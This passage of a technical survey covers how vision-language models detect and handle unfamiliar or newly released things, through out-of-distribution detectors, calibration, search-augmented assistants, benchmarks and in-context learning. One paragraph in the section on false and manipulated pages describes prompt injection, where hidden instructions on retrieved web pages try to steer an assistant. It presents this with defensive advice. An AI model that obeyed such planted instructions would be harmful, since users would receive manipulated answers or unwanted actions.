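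On the standard test, NegLabel has an FPR95 of 25.40% and an AUROC of 94.21%. With randomly chosen words, FPR95 rises to 34.69%. FPR95 also depends on the number of words. It is 36.14% with 1,000 words and 31.67% with 50,000.

Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why adding many words helps. Suppose each added word matches a known image with probability p₁ and an unknown one with a higher probability p₂. With M independent words, the expected difference in the number of matches is M(p₂ − p₁), while random variation grows only with √M, so more words should separate the groups better. Past some point, though, the remaining words are too close to the known labels to help. In this model, if the new car looks like a car on the list, p₂ is nearly equal to p₁, and extra words help very little.

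NegLabel's performance depends heavily on its word list. When Peng and colleagues replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, NegLabel's average FPR95 rose from 25.40% to 48.06%. On iNaturalist it rose from 1.91% to 65.43%, probably because the common words include few names of species. NegLabel's excellent result on iNaturalist thus seems to depend on a word list that includes the names of the unknown things, or at least of their close relatives, and no list can include the name of a product that doesn't exist yet.

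Peng and colleagues also try to improve the choice of words. They treat the word list as a mixture in which a share π is related to the known labels. If Q is the distribution of the whole list and P⁺ that of the related words, the unrelated words have the distribution

$$P^-=\frac{Q-\pi P^+}{1-\pi}$$

The method estimates the related part from slightly altered copies of the known labels' embeddings and subtracts it, with π set to 0.5. FPR95 falls to 22.37%, a modest improvement over NegLabel. The paper's formula multiplies the similarities by a temperature of 0.01, which would make all labels score almost the same. Presumably the code divides by the temperature, as NegLabel does.

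InterNeg, from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), compares candidate words with photographs of the known categories instead of with their names. It averages the embeddings of 16 photographs per category and keeps a word only if it is farther from every average than that category's own label is. This change alone cuts FPR95 from 25.40% to 24.12%. The method needs no training on known images, but for ImageNet it needs 16,000 labelled photographs.

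*NegAS* (2026) extends added labels to object detection, where a model must find and label several objects in one picture. It uses a language model to generate candidate labels from the names of the known categories, then compares each candidate with every known label. A recent language model could supply newer names than WordNet contains, but an older CLIP-type model may still have no useful embedding for them.

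### Detectors that adapt while running

The largest gains in 2026 come from detectors that use the images they have already processed. CoEvo, from *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* by Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), starts with NegLabel's words and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. For each new image it takes four steps:

1. Compute one score from the labels, at a temperature of 0.01, and another from stored image embeddings. Combine them with 80% of the weight on the labels.
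2. Find the value that best splits recent scores into a high group and a low group. If the image's score is close to that value, skip the next step.
3. If the image is clearly unknown, add the five words that fit it best to the added labels and store its embedding among the unknown ones. If it is clearly known, add the five words that fit it worst and store its embedding under the best known label.
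4. Compute both scores again, now with 80% of the weight on the stored images.

CoEvo, which updates both the words and the stored images, has an FPR95 of 10.22% on the standard test. Updating only the words gives 21.77%, and updating only the stored images gives 17.41%. The paper's headline reduction of 45.98% is relative to AdaNeg, an earlier adaptive detector with an FPR95 of 18.92%, so the difference is 8.7 points. CSP, another earlier method in the same table, has 17.51%. CoEvo is slower than NegLabel, processing 408 images per second compared with 962.

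CoEvo's advantage over NegLabel shrinks when unknown images are rare, as they usually are in practice. Tang and colleagues varied the ratio of known to unknown images, using SUN scenes as the unknown ones. With equal numbers of each, FPR95 was 5.27% for CoEvo and 21.55% for NegLabel. With 100 known images for every unknown one, it was 14.77% for CoEvo and 19.69% for NegLabel. That test had only 100 unknown images, so its figures are rough.

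InterNeg also learns from the images it processes. When an image is clearly unknown, the method searches for an artificial "word" whose text embedding is close to the image's and adds that word to the list. This step lowers FPR95 from 24.12% to 14.04%, which accounts for most of InterNeg's improvement.

*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* goes further and replaces the label embeddings. Its argument is that the best reference point for a category is a combination of image embeddings, while the embedding of a name has a part that no combination of images can match. If r_y is the text embedding of label y, w_y the best reference point, and S the space that the image embeddings span, then

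$$\sum_y\|r_y-w_y\|^2\;\ge\;\sum_y 2\big(1-\|\mathrm{Proj}_S(r_y)\|\big)$$

The inequality is a weak basis for the paper's conclusion that better prompts can't close this gap. Embeddings from the CLIP model in these tests have 512 dimensions, so 512 images with linearly independent embeddings span the whole space, which makes the right-hand side zero.

The method starts from the text embeddings and shifts them slightly with each clearly known or clearly unknown image, using CLIP's own predictions in place of correct labels. It works well, with an FPR95 of 12.79%.

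The table lists results on the standard test, all from CLIP models of the same size. Each row comes from the paper that introduced the method.

| Method | What it uses | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Known labels only | 42.74 | 90.77 |
| NegLabel | 10,000 added words | 25.40 | 94.21 |
| Debiased mining | A corrected estimate for the added words | 22.37 | 94.52 |
| InterNeg | Words chosen with photographs, plus artificial words | 14.04 | 97.43 |
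| Modality-gap correction | Reference points learned during use | 12.79 | 97.75 |
| CoEvo | Words and stored images that change during use | 10.22 | 97.95 |

Adaptation could make the new-car failure worse. CoEvo would probably classify the first SU7 as clearly known and store its embedding under "Porsche Taycan". The next SU7 would then score even higher because it would match the stored embedding of the first. The modality-gap method has a similar weakness because it would move its reference point for the Taycan towards the SU7. InterNeg is safer in this respect because it learns only from images it classifies as unknown, but it would still accept the car. Operators of adaptive detectors should be able to inspect and clear what the detectors have stored.

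### Using the inner layers

All these scores use the image encoder's final output. *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) also uses the encoder's intermediate layers, which may keep details that the final embedding loses. It selects layers that add information to the final one and records how similar each selected layer's output is to every known label. Two images can have the same highest similarity but quite different patterns across layers and labels, and MCM discards that difference.

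CLASP combines this pattern with a compressed version of the image features into one vector h. It then fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the vectors of known images, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far a new image lies from the mean:

$$d^2=(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

This squared Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. A large distance means the image is unusual.

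In principle, CLASP suits the new car better than the other methods do, because it measures whether the model's whole response is typical. If an inner layer responds differently to an SU7 and a Taycan, that difference can affect the score even when the model labels the SU7 a Taycan. But the evidence so far comes only from medical images. On tissue slides from the MIDOG collection, CLASP has an AUROC of 87.54% with one medical model, UniMedCLIP. With another, BioMedCLIP, it does worse than the same kind of distance computed from image features alone. The unknown slides also differ from the known ones in how laboratories produced them, so part of the score may reflect equipment. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that new categories remain difficult. CLASP also needs many known images (1,815 in this test), though they don't need labels.

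### Unknown things that resemble known ones

The standard test is easy because textures and landscapes don't look much like most ImageNet categories. Researchers therefore distinguish "far" unknowns from "near" ones, which resemble the known categories. They don't always draw the boundary in the same place. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists iNaturalist as near, while Tang and colleagues follow a benchmark that treats it as far. It helps to check which images two "near" scores cover before comparing them.

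On two harder collections, SSB-hard and NINCO, most of the progress disappears. Tang and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 79.02% for MCM, 69.45% for NegLabel and 64.64% for CoEvo, so even CoEvo accepts almost two thirds of the unknown images. InterNeg has a similar FPR95 (65.43%) but a better AUROC than CoEvo (82.20% against 75.37%), so it ranks images better overall without detecting more of the unknown ones at the usual threshold.

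Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared nine detectors and found that none was consistently best. One of their tests, ImageNet-X, divides closely related ImageNet categories into known and unknown. For example, the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees, another dog breed, is unknown. Two other tests use photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and satellite images of buildings and land. The table gives AUROC for MCM and for every method that came first in at least one column.

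| Method | Far unknowns | Near unknowns | ImageNet-X | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.52 | 63.72 | 74.32 | 76.42 | 52.80 |
| NegLabel | 94.83 | 70.44 | 72.15 | 78.74 | 53.73 |
| CLIPN-A | 93.76 | 82.51 | 77.08 | 61.60 | 55.89 |
| CoOp | 92.38 | 67.54 | 76.63 | 71.35 | 56.44 |
| NegPrompt | 92.73 | 76.91 | 80.95 | 57.62 | 56.33 |

CLIPN-A has an extra text encoder for statements that something is not in the picture. CoOp is the prompt-tuning method from the repair experiments above. NegPrompt learns negative prompts from 16 pictures per category.

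NegLabel is best on far unknowns but falls below plain MCM on ImageNet-X, probably because of how it chooses words. If the known list is full of dog breeds, its selection rule tends to exclude other breeds, which are the words needed to flag a Great Pyrenees as unknown. When Noda and colleagues added drawings, degraded pictures and other variants to ImageNet-X, every method lost between 3.7 and 7.3 points.

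On satellite images, all nine methods perform close to chance. On wildlife images, CLIP without further training names only 7.63% of the known animals correctly in one of the two test sets. CoOp and NegPrompt raise that to 40.79% and 36.24%, yet both are worse than MCM at spotting unknown animals, so improving a classifier doesn't guarantee a better detector. The unknown wildlife images also include empty frames, so a good score there may partly reflect a method's ability to tell whether an animal is present at all.

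### From unlisted to new

CLIP had probably learned most of the things these tests count as unknown (see the first section). The four collections in the standard test, for example, date from 2010 to 2018, before CLIP's training cutoff.

Ming and colleagues' results for car models are an example of a misleadingly good score. With a list of car models as the known labels, MCM has a nearly perfect FPR95 of 0.08%, but the unknown images were again wild species, scenes and textures. The result therefore shows only that CLIP can tell a car from something as different as a forest. MCM also separates dogs from wolves well on a short list of labels (an FPR95 of 5.00% in a test that includes this pair), but CLIP had very probably already learned about wolves.

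A better test for an operator would use two groups of unknown images. One would show things from after the training cutoff, such as recently launched cars, and the other would show older cars deliberately left off the operator's list. If the detector catches 60% of the omitted older cars but only 30% of the new ones (invented numbers), the gap roughly measures how much newness adds to the difficulty. The two groups should resemble the listed cars about equally, or the gap may reflect appearance instead. It also helps to record which label each accepted car received. The newest Pokémon in LAION-Beyond could serve for a first trial.

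Reviewing only the flagged images will miss the lookalikes, because the detector accepts them. An operator should also check a random sample of accepted images for each important label. If 2% of the photographs labelled "Porsche Taycan" actually show an SU7, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one SU7. A sudden rise in the number of images labelled "Porsche Taycan" is a good reason to take that sample early.

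## Deciding when an assistant should search, and checking what it finds

When a photograph shows something unfamiliar, a multimodal assistant has an option that a classifier lacks: it can look the thing up. Suppose someone photographs a Xiaomi SU7 and asks how far it can drive on one charge. An assistant with a 2022 training cutoff can't know, but Xiaomi publishes the figure. To find it, the assistant has to take roughly these steps:

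1. Judge whether it recognises the car, and choose between answering, declining and searching.
2. Search with the photograph, since it has no name to search for.
3. Compare the cars in the results with the one in the photograph.
4. Search for the range by name.
5. Answer, and link to the page that gives the figure.

The early mistakes are the hardest to notice. If the assistant mistakes the SU7 for a Porsche Taycan, it may look up the Taycan's range and cite an accurate page about the wrong car. If the photograph shows a whole street, the image search may match a building instead of the car. The results may also include an older car that looks similar. Even if the assistant identifies the car correctly, it may copy the range of a different version.

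### Asking the model how sure it is

The cheapest way to find out whether a model recognises something is to ask for a confidence score along with the answer. So far this has worked badly. On WorldVQA, the naming test by Zhou and colleagues, each model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A common way to judge such ratings is the expected calibration error, which sorts the answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

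$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here n is the number of answers and n_b the number in band b. Moonshot AI's *Introducing WorldVQA* reports that every model was overconfident. The lowest error was 37.9%, for Moonshot's own Kimi-K2.5. According to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*, Gemini 3 Pro said it was at least 95% confident in over 85% of cases, although no model named half of the things correctly.

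When most of a model's confidence scores lie between 95 and 100, they contain little information about which answers are wrong. An operator can't correct this by subtraction, as they could if the model always overstated its confidence by the same amount.

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much* found better calibration in models that work with the image while they reason. However, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) gives a reason to distrust even a well-calibrated score, which seems to depend little on whether the model's own reasoning supports the answer. In 64–73% of cases, changing parts of a model's written reasoning barely changed its stated confidence in what it had seen. That share rose to 70–79% after training meant to improve calibration.

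### Asking more than once

A more informative check is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model answered every question about an image 15 times, at a setting that makes the wording and content vary. The same model then grouped the answers by meaning, putting two together only if each implied the other.

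*HalluScan* (2026) gives the usual formula for the disagreement. If a share p_k of the answers falls in group k, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{M}p_k\log p_k$$

where M is the number of groups. Suppose that ten answers about the SU7 include "Porsche Taycan" six times, "Tesla Model S" three times and "BYD Seal" once. Then H is 0.90. Dividing by log 10, the highest possible value for ten answers, gives 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a fair reason to search.

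If all ten answers are "Porsche Taycan", H is 0 and the check misses the mistake. This is quite likely for a car with one close lookalike, so the check detects uncertainty better than confident errors. The grouping rule can also cause false alarms. "Taycan" implies "Porsche" but not the reverse, so a model that gives both answers seems inconsistent. Asking for a fixed level of detail, such as maker and model, should reduce these false alarms.

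### Teaching a model to decline

During training, a developer can compare a model's repeated answers with the correct one, which also exposes confident errors. In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5 answer each question ten times. They counted a question as known if at least seven answers were right and as unknown otherwise. They then trained the model to answer the known questions and say "I don't know" to the unknown ones.

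The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter version on 3,000 test questions, 40% of which were unknown to the original model. All figures are percentages of all 3,000 questions. The first method trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. The other three also train it to favour those responses over the rejected ones.

| Training | Correct answers | Unknown questions declined | Total |
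|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 |
| Imitation (SFT) | 34.4 | 32.7 | 67.1 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 51.9 | 5.5 | 57.4 |
| Preferences (CPO) | 44.4 | 13.9 | 58.3 |
| Preferences (ORPO) | 45.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 |

Imitation has the best total, but it lowers the model's share of correct answers by 11.4 points, largely because the model declines questions it could have answered. ORPO avoids that loss, but the model still answers almost two thirds of the questions it doesn't know. The paper's headline improvement, from 57.9% to 67.3%, comes from a second test with examples in the prompt, where CPO did better.

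LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and current assistants may be better at judging which questions they can answer. The trade-off matters less for an assistant with search, because it can treat "I don't know" as a signal to search. Declining a question it could have answered then leads only to an unnecessary search.

### When a search is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the assistant is right from memory and q its chance after searching. Say that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, a search costs s and declining is worth 0. The expected values are

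$$V_{\text{answer}}=p-c(1-p),\qquad V_{\text{search}}=q-c(1-q)-s$$

so searching beats answering from memory when (q − p)(1 + c) > s. With p = 0.3, q = 0.6, s = 0.1 and c = 1 (invented numbers), answering is worth −0.4 and searching 0.1. If a wrong answer costs 2 instead, searching is worth −0.3 and it is better to decline. An assistant can also decline after a search that finds nothing convincing, which makes searching somewhat more attractive than the formula suggests.

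An assistant rarely knows p or q, but it can learn the choice by trial and error. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MMSearch-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way with reinforcement learning. The model tried each question eight times, and training made the better attempts more likely. Each attempt allowed up to two searches. An image search returned five matching pages as thumbnails and titles, while a text search returned summaries of up to five pages. The reward was

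$$R=(1-\alpha)\,A\,P+\alpha F$$

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, F is 1 if the output follows the required format, and α is 0.1. P is 1 if the model didn't search and lower if it did.

In the correct format, a right answer from memory earns a reward of 1.0 and a wrong answer earns 0.1. Wu and colleagues set the "penalty factor" to 0.1, which could mean either that P falls to 0.1 or that it falls by 0.1, to 0.9. A right answer after a search would earn 0.19 under the first reading and 0.91 under the second. The second is more plausible, because removing the penalty raised the average reward only slightly. With P = 0.9, searching gives a higher expected reward than answering from memory when 0.9q > p, where q is the chance of being right after a search and p is the chance of being right from memory. If q is 60%, the model should answer from memory only when p is above 54%.

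The training set contained about 3,400 questions that needed a search and 1,600 that didn't. A question counted as not needing a search if a preliminary version of the model answered it correctly without searching in at least one of eight attempts. The table gives average results on five tests, with search use as a share of the maximum allowed.

| Model | Accuracy | Search use |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no search | 21.9 | 0 |
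| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, always two searches | 51.6 | 100 |
| MMSearch-R1-7B | 54.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, always two searches | 55.1 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, always two searches | 62.1 | 100 |

MMSearch-R1 used 88.5% of its allowed searches on a test of recent news and 42.5% on SimpleVQA, a test of general factual knowledge, so it adapted its searching to the material. Without either the penalty or the balanced training set, its search use rose to nearly 100%. It beat the untrained model by 3 points, and still beat it when both had to search every time, so it had learned not only when to search but also how to write better queries and use the results better.

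Declining to answer earns the same 0.1 reward as a wrong answer, so the model has no incentive to report that a search failed. Training an assistant to say "I couldn't identify this" would require rewarding that response more than a wrong answer.

Later tests also gave MMSearch-R1 much lower scores. In *Glance-or-Gaze*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured 24.7% on InfoSeek, a test with questions from Wikipedia, and 23.9% on LiveVQA, compared with the 55.1% and 48.4% that Wu and colleagues had reported. In the later tests, the untrained model with compulsory search averaged 44.4%, against 36.9% for MMSearch-R1. As with other LiveVQA scores, the choice of questions and graders probably affects these scores, as does the choice of search tools.

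*SAAS* (2026) makes it easier for a model to learn when it needs to search. The method runs one group of attempts without search and another with it, then penalises searches on questions that the model can answer without them. It repeats the comparison during training because a question that needs a search at first may not need one later.

### Searching by picture or by name

The right kind of search depends on what the model doesn't know. DBAgent, the agent in *Learning to Search* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is designed to search by text when the model recognises something but lacks a fact about it, and to search by image first when the model doesn't recognise it. When the agent found the right Wikipedia article, 70.4% of its answers were correct, but 88.6% were wrong when it found the wrong article.

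The first match in an image search may not be the right page, because the user's picture and the reference picture may differ in viewpoint or background (*ProMSA*, 2026). ProMSA's agent can search again and skip pages it has already seen, up to a fixed limit. Simply returning more matches didn't help DBAgent, whose accuracy on InfoSeek fell from 48.7% to 46.6% with three image matches instead of one.

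Searching with a crowded photograph causes a different problem, because the image alone doesn't show which part the question is about. In *DeepMMSearch-R1*, Narayan, Xu and colleagues (2025) let the model describe the relevant object in a short phrase, such as "the silver car on the left". A second model, Grounding DINO, finds the object and crops the image to it, and the search uses only the cropped part. Cropping raised average accuracy by 1.75 points across six tests. Letting the model rewrite its text query after poor results also helped on average.

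Reinforcement learning then made the model much more selective about cropping. On DynVQA, a test with changing facts, the share of questions on which it cropped fell by 36.8 points. Average accuracy over the six tests rose from 56.2% to 57.1%, so some of the earlier crops were evidently unnecessary.

In Glance-or-Gaze, the assistant proposes several image regions and selects those worth searching, which added 1.5 points for one base model and 1.8 for another. Bai and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand and found that reinforcement learning raised the share of suitable crops from 59% to 75%. It also raised the share of wrong crops that the model detected and reconsidered from 30% to 70%. However, an automatic check on a larger set found relevant information in only 48.9% of the crops selected after training.

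The reward in Glance-or-Gaze did not penalize searching, and the trained models answered fewer than 3% of questions without a search. Searching this often may be fine for a test of obscure things, but it is wasteful for an assistant that mostly receives photographs of familiar things, such as cats.

Needless searches can also lower accuracy. Narayan and colleagues compared direct answers with a workflow that always ran an image search and then a text search. On A-OKVQA, whose questions mostly need no search, the workflow lowered o3's accuracy from 89.8% to 50.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 82.8% to 32.6%.

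These drops are so large that the workflow's instructions or summaries may have caused part of them. On SimpleVQA, the same kind of workflow lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 18 points in Narayan and colleagues' tests but raised it by 13 in Wu and colleagues' tests. An operator should therefore include some easy, familiar pictures when testing a search system, to see whether the search results are confusing the assistant.

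### Comparing candidates with the picture

A reverse-image search returns pictures that look similar, so its top match is only a candidate. To check it, the assistant can look up more pictures of that candidate by name and compare them with the user's photograph. Differences are more useful than similarities. For example, many electric sedans have a smooth roofline, but a clearly different headlight is enough to rule out a candidate.

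This requires searching for images by text, which many earlier systems could not do. *ModalSearcher* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to choose freely among four tools: text search, image search by text, reverse-image search on a selected region, and a page reader. The model trained first on about 16,000 example searches, mostly produced by GPT-5.4, and then by running its own searches on the live web.

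ModalSearcher averages 57.0% on five tests, 16.2 points more than the base model with the same workflow and tools. The base model scored 21.8% without tools and 40.7% with them, so the tools and the training contributed about equally. GPT-5 scored 55.9% in the same workflow. Two of the five tests, LiveVQA and FVQA, also supplied training questions, which may have raised ModalSearcher's score a little. On two other tests that Yin and colleagues didn't build, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 33.4% and from 5.5% to 21.3%.

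Without tools, the trained model scored 14.4% on a set of four tests and the base model scored 14.0%, so the training had taught the model to search but added almost no knowledge. This is encouraging for handling new concepts, because search skills shouldn't go out of date as quickly as facts do.

Removing only image search by text lowered ModalSearcher's score by 9.2 points on VisBrowse, which requires finding new visual evidence, but by just 1.6 points on MMSearch. Even after training, 51.6% of the model's image searches by text repeated an earlier one, down from 70.8% before training.

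In August 2025, the news agency AFP reported that xAI's assistant, Grok, had misidentified an AFP photograph of a starving girl in Gaza as one of a girl in Yemen in 2018. The photograph was only days old. Grok acknowledged the mistake when challenged, but repeated it the next day. This is the same kind of error as calling an SU7 a Porsche, because Grok mistook a new image for an older, widely published one. Finding AFP's original caption and comparing the two photographs would probably have been enough to identify the new one correctly.

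### FIKA-Bench

In *FIKA-BENCH*, Li and Peng (2026) tested the whole sequence on 311 photographs. The assistant must give an exact name, such as the model of a racket, the species of a plant or the title of a museum piece, and a broader name counts as wrong. Most of these things are obscure but not new, so the test measures whether an assistant can identify something it doesn't know, whether or not that thing appeared after training.

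The largest group of candidates came from six older image collections, with 9,110 pictures in all. Li and Peng filtered them as follows:

1. Qwen3-VL-8B tried to name everything without tools. The 2,820 pictures in its weakest classes went on to the next step.
2. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash tried those pictures, also without tools. Li and Peng kept only wrong answers from classes with accuracy below 40%, which left 435 pictures.
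3. They searched the web for near-identical copies and removed a picture if a copy gave away the answer, or if they couldn't tell. This left 353.
4. People checked the labels and corrected 257 of the 353. Many were too broad. One collection, for example, treats the Boeing 737-900 and 737-900ER as the same aircraft.
5. They dropped any picture for which they couldn't find a web page supporting the answer.

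Only 97 pictures survived. Li and Peng added 98 from other public collections and 116 that volunteers had taken in daily life.

The difficulty filter ran before anyone had corrected the labels, which is a weakness because a model's right answer could be marked wrong and keep an easy picture in the set. This may help explain why Kimi-K2.6, with no tools, named 44.6% of the vehicles and aircraft from public collections. The volunteers' pictures may not have gone through the difficulty filter, since the paper's list of sources mentions only review, evidence collection and privacy checks for them.

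The table gives accuracy for the main systems. OpenClaw and OpenCode are agent frameworks, which let a model call tools repeatedly before it answers. In two of the agents, the language model MiniMax-M2.7 makes the decisions and Qwen3-VL-8B inspects the pictures.

| System | Tools | Public | Daily life | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | No | 21.5 | 31.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | No | 16.9 | 26.7 | 20.6 |
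| GPT-5-mini | No | 15.4 | 20.7 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | No | 13.8 | 25.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, OpenClaw | Yes | 13.3 | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 6.7 | 12.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, OpenClaw | Yes | 8.2 | 23.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, OpenCode | Yes | 7.7 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| MiniMax with Qwen3-VL-8B, OpenClaw | Yes | 7.7 | 20.7 | 12.5 |
| MiniMax with Qwen3-VL-8B, OpenCode | Yes | 7.7 | 14.7 | 10.3 |

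A model without tools got the best score, 25.1%. In OpenClaw, tools raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 9.0% to 13.8%, or from 28 correct answers to 43. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B rose from 18.3% to 19.0%, only two more correct answers.

Li and Peng suggest that agents do better on everyday photographs because these contain more context and searchable detail. But Qwen3.5-397B also scores 12 points higher on them without tools, so the photographs themselves are probably easier.

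Much of the trouble came from failed tool calls. In OpenClaw, 90.1% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls failed, and 519 of the 544 failures were requests for a tool that wasn't available under that name. Only about 60 calls worked, so searching probably didn't produce all 15 of the extra right answers. The prompts were also worded differently with and without tools, which could account for some of them. In OpenCode, the same model used a tool on fewer than half of the questions.

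Li and Peng sorted the errors of the four agents that use Qwen3-VL-8B. Overall, 53.7% of the errors involved finding the wrong thing, retrieving the wrong evidence or misjudging the picture. This share ranged from 41.4% for OpenCode to 63.4% for OpenClaw, both without MiniMax. Empty or failed outputs made up 37.9% of OpenCode's errors and 2.6% of OpenClaw's. With MiniMax in control, OpenCode had fewer failed outputs (12.9%) but more wrong identifications and confusions between close relatives.

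A specialised tool helped more than general search did. Of 43 aircraft pictures, Qwen3.5-397B in OpenClaw originally got 9 right, compared with 13 when it could remember earlier examples and 15 with a tool for looking up the registration painted on an aircraft. The registration identifies one particular aircraft, so the agent doesn't have to judge small differences in shape. For cars, a legible badge or model name could serve the same purpose.

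These scores don't show the best that current systems can do, because Li and Peng didn't test the strongest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and didn't give Kimi-K2.6 any tools. The difficulty filter also used models related to GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, so those two may be at the same disadvantage as the models that filtered LiveVQA. The results do show that adding a search tool to a weak model can help very little, especially if nobody checks whether the calls succeed.

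### False and manipulated pages

A search can introduce errors beyond those a frozen model makes because its data is old. Narayan and colleagues warn that retrieved pages may be biased, outdated or misleading, and that automatic summaries can amplify the problem. The risk is greater for new things because few pages describe them. In the first days after a product launch, a speculative drawing or a mislabelled photograph may rank close to the maker's own page. Someone can also deliberately publish a false page for assistants to find.

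Some pages contain instructions meant for the assistant, such as to recommend a certain product or open another link. This attack is known as prompt injection. The instructions can be invisible to people, for example white text on a white background. The assistant should treat everything it retrieves as evidence about the question and never as a command. Since models don't follow this rule reliably, the surrounding software should also prevent a page from triggering purchases, messages or access to private files.

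For ordinary false information, the most useful checks are the ones a careful journalist would make:

- Prefer a source in a position to know, such as the manufacturer, an official register or the agency that took the photograph.
- Look for a second source that did its own work. Ten sites that copied the same post are one source.
- Compare dates. An old photograph can't show a recent event, and a page from before a car's launch may describe a prototype.
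- Check that the page describes the thing in the picture, including the right version of it.

The assistant should then show the user the page it relied on and, where possible, the matching picture. If two candidates still fit, it should name both rather than pick one. Narayan and colleagues also recommend filtering content and keeping people involved when the stakes are high.

An operator can test these defences by planting false pages among the search results for about a hundred questions with known answers, then measuring how often the assistant changes a right answer to the planted one. Including some irrelevant pages is also useful, since those may have been enough to mislead o3 on A-OKVQA.

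## Teaching an assistant a new concept from example images

Search helps only if someone has published the answer. A factory with an unreleased part may have the only pictures of it, but its staff can still teach an assistant the part's name through the prompt. This is in-context learning, and it takes three steps:

1. Put a few pictures of the new thing in the prompt, each with its name.
2. Add pictures of similar things with their own names, if there is room.
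3. Attach a fresh picture and ask what it shows.

The method works with closed assistants because it doesn't need the weights. But someone must already know the concept and have pictures of it.

The examples add k(v + l) tokens to the input for every question, where k is the number of pictures, v is the number of tokens per picture, and l is the number of tokens per label. Twelve pictures of 1,000 tokens with 20-token labels (invented numbers) add 12,240 tokens per question, or about 122 million a day for a service that answers 10,000 questions daily. Many providers charge less when successive requests begin with the same text and images, so it is cheaper to keep the same examples at the start of each request.

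Showing the model example pictures does not change its weights, so it does not retain the concept after the conversation. It computes vectors for the pictures, uses them to generate its answer, and starts the next conversation without them. An application can save the pictures and insert them into later conversations, but the model has to process them each time. Name learning, by contrast, produces a trained vector that can be used without the pictures.

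### What the model takes from the examples

Zhao and Yu (2026) report in *The Value of Being Wrong* that Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly named 14.8% of the birds in a photograph test without examples. It named 81.2% when given similar-looking labelled photographs as examples, drawn from a collection of about 6,000.

Much of this gain comes from having the right name in the prompt. When Zhao and Yu limited the collection to photographs that the model already classified correctly, 77 of the 200 species had no examples left. Accuracy on those species was 11.7%, compared with 80.0% when the examples came from photographs the model had misclassified. The model seems to be good at matching a picture to one of the names in the prompt, which is a problem when none of them is right.

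These birds are also not new. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) separates tasks that a model could do without examples from tasks that only the examples define, such as recognising a category with an invented name. Success on the second kind is much better evidence that the model learned from the examples.

Models also rely heavily on the text around the pictures. Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Watch and Learn*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on two tasks with a hidden rule, such as an arithmetic operation on two numbers in a picture. It scored 99.8% when the examples were text. With pictures, it scored 78.3% if the question described the task and 44.8% if it didn't. dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, found a similar reliance on text in image captioning. Adding a sentence about what distinguishes the new concept, such as the shape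 of a new car's headlights, is therefore probably worthwhile.

Training can reduce this weakness. Shabtay and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 23,578 exercises in which only the labelled pictures revealed the rule. Average accuracy on 11 other tasks rose from 62.3% to 77.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions about single images. On a test that gives everyday objects made-up names, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 98.2%. On five of the tasks, the small model matched Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 5 (76.2% against 76.1%).

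### The Novel Visual References Dataset

*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tests how readily models adopt a new name and how far they extend it. Its Novel Visual References Dataset contains 90 objects, shown in 19,176 images made with Google's image generators. Every object has a made-up name. Thirty of the objects are entirely invented, 30 combine familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster, and 30 are ordinary things, such as a chair called "blomwich".

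Tür and colleagues altered each object in 11 ways, each applied in up to 20 cumulative steps. Five of the alterations affect only image quality, size or colour. The other six change the texture, background, drawing style or shape, or add or remove parts. The five models were Qwen2-VL-7B, Idefics3-8B, Molmo2-8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the naming test, the prompt contained one picture of the object with its new name and four pictures of similar-looking things with ordinary names. The model then had to fill in the name for an altered version of the object. All five models used the new name most often for invented objects and least often for ordinary ones, and the combinations fell in between. GPT-4o mini was especially likely to use ordinary names.

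A model might assign the new name a high probability but still write another one. For the three open models, Tür and colleagues therefore also measured the average log-probability of the name's three tokens, the average used in perplexity. This value was low for ordinary objects at every step of alteration, which supports the naming result.

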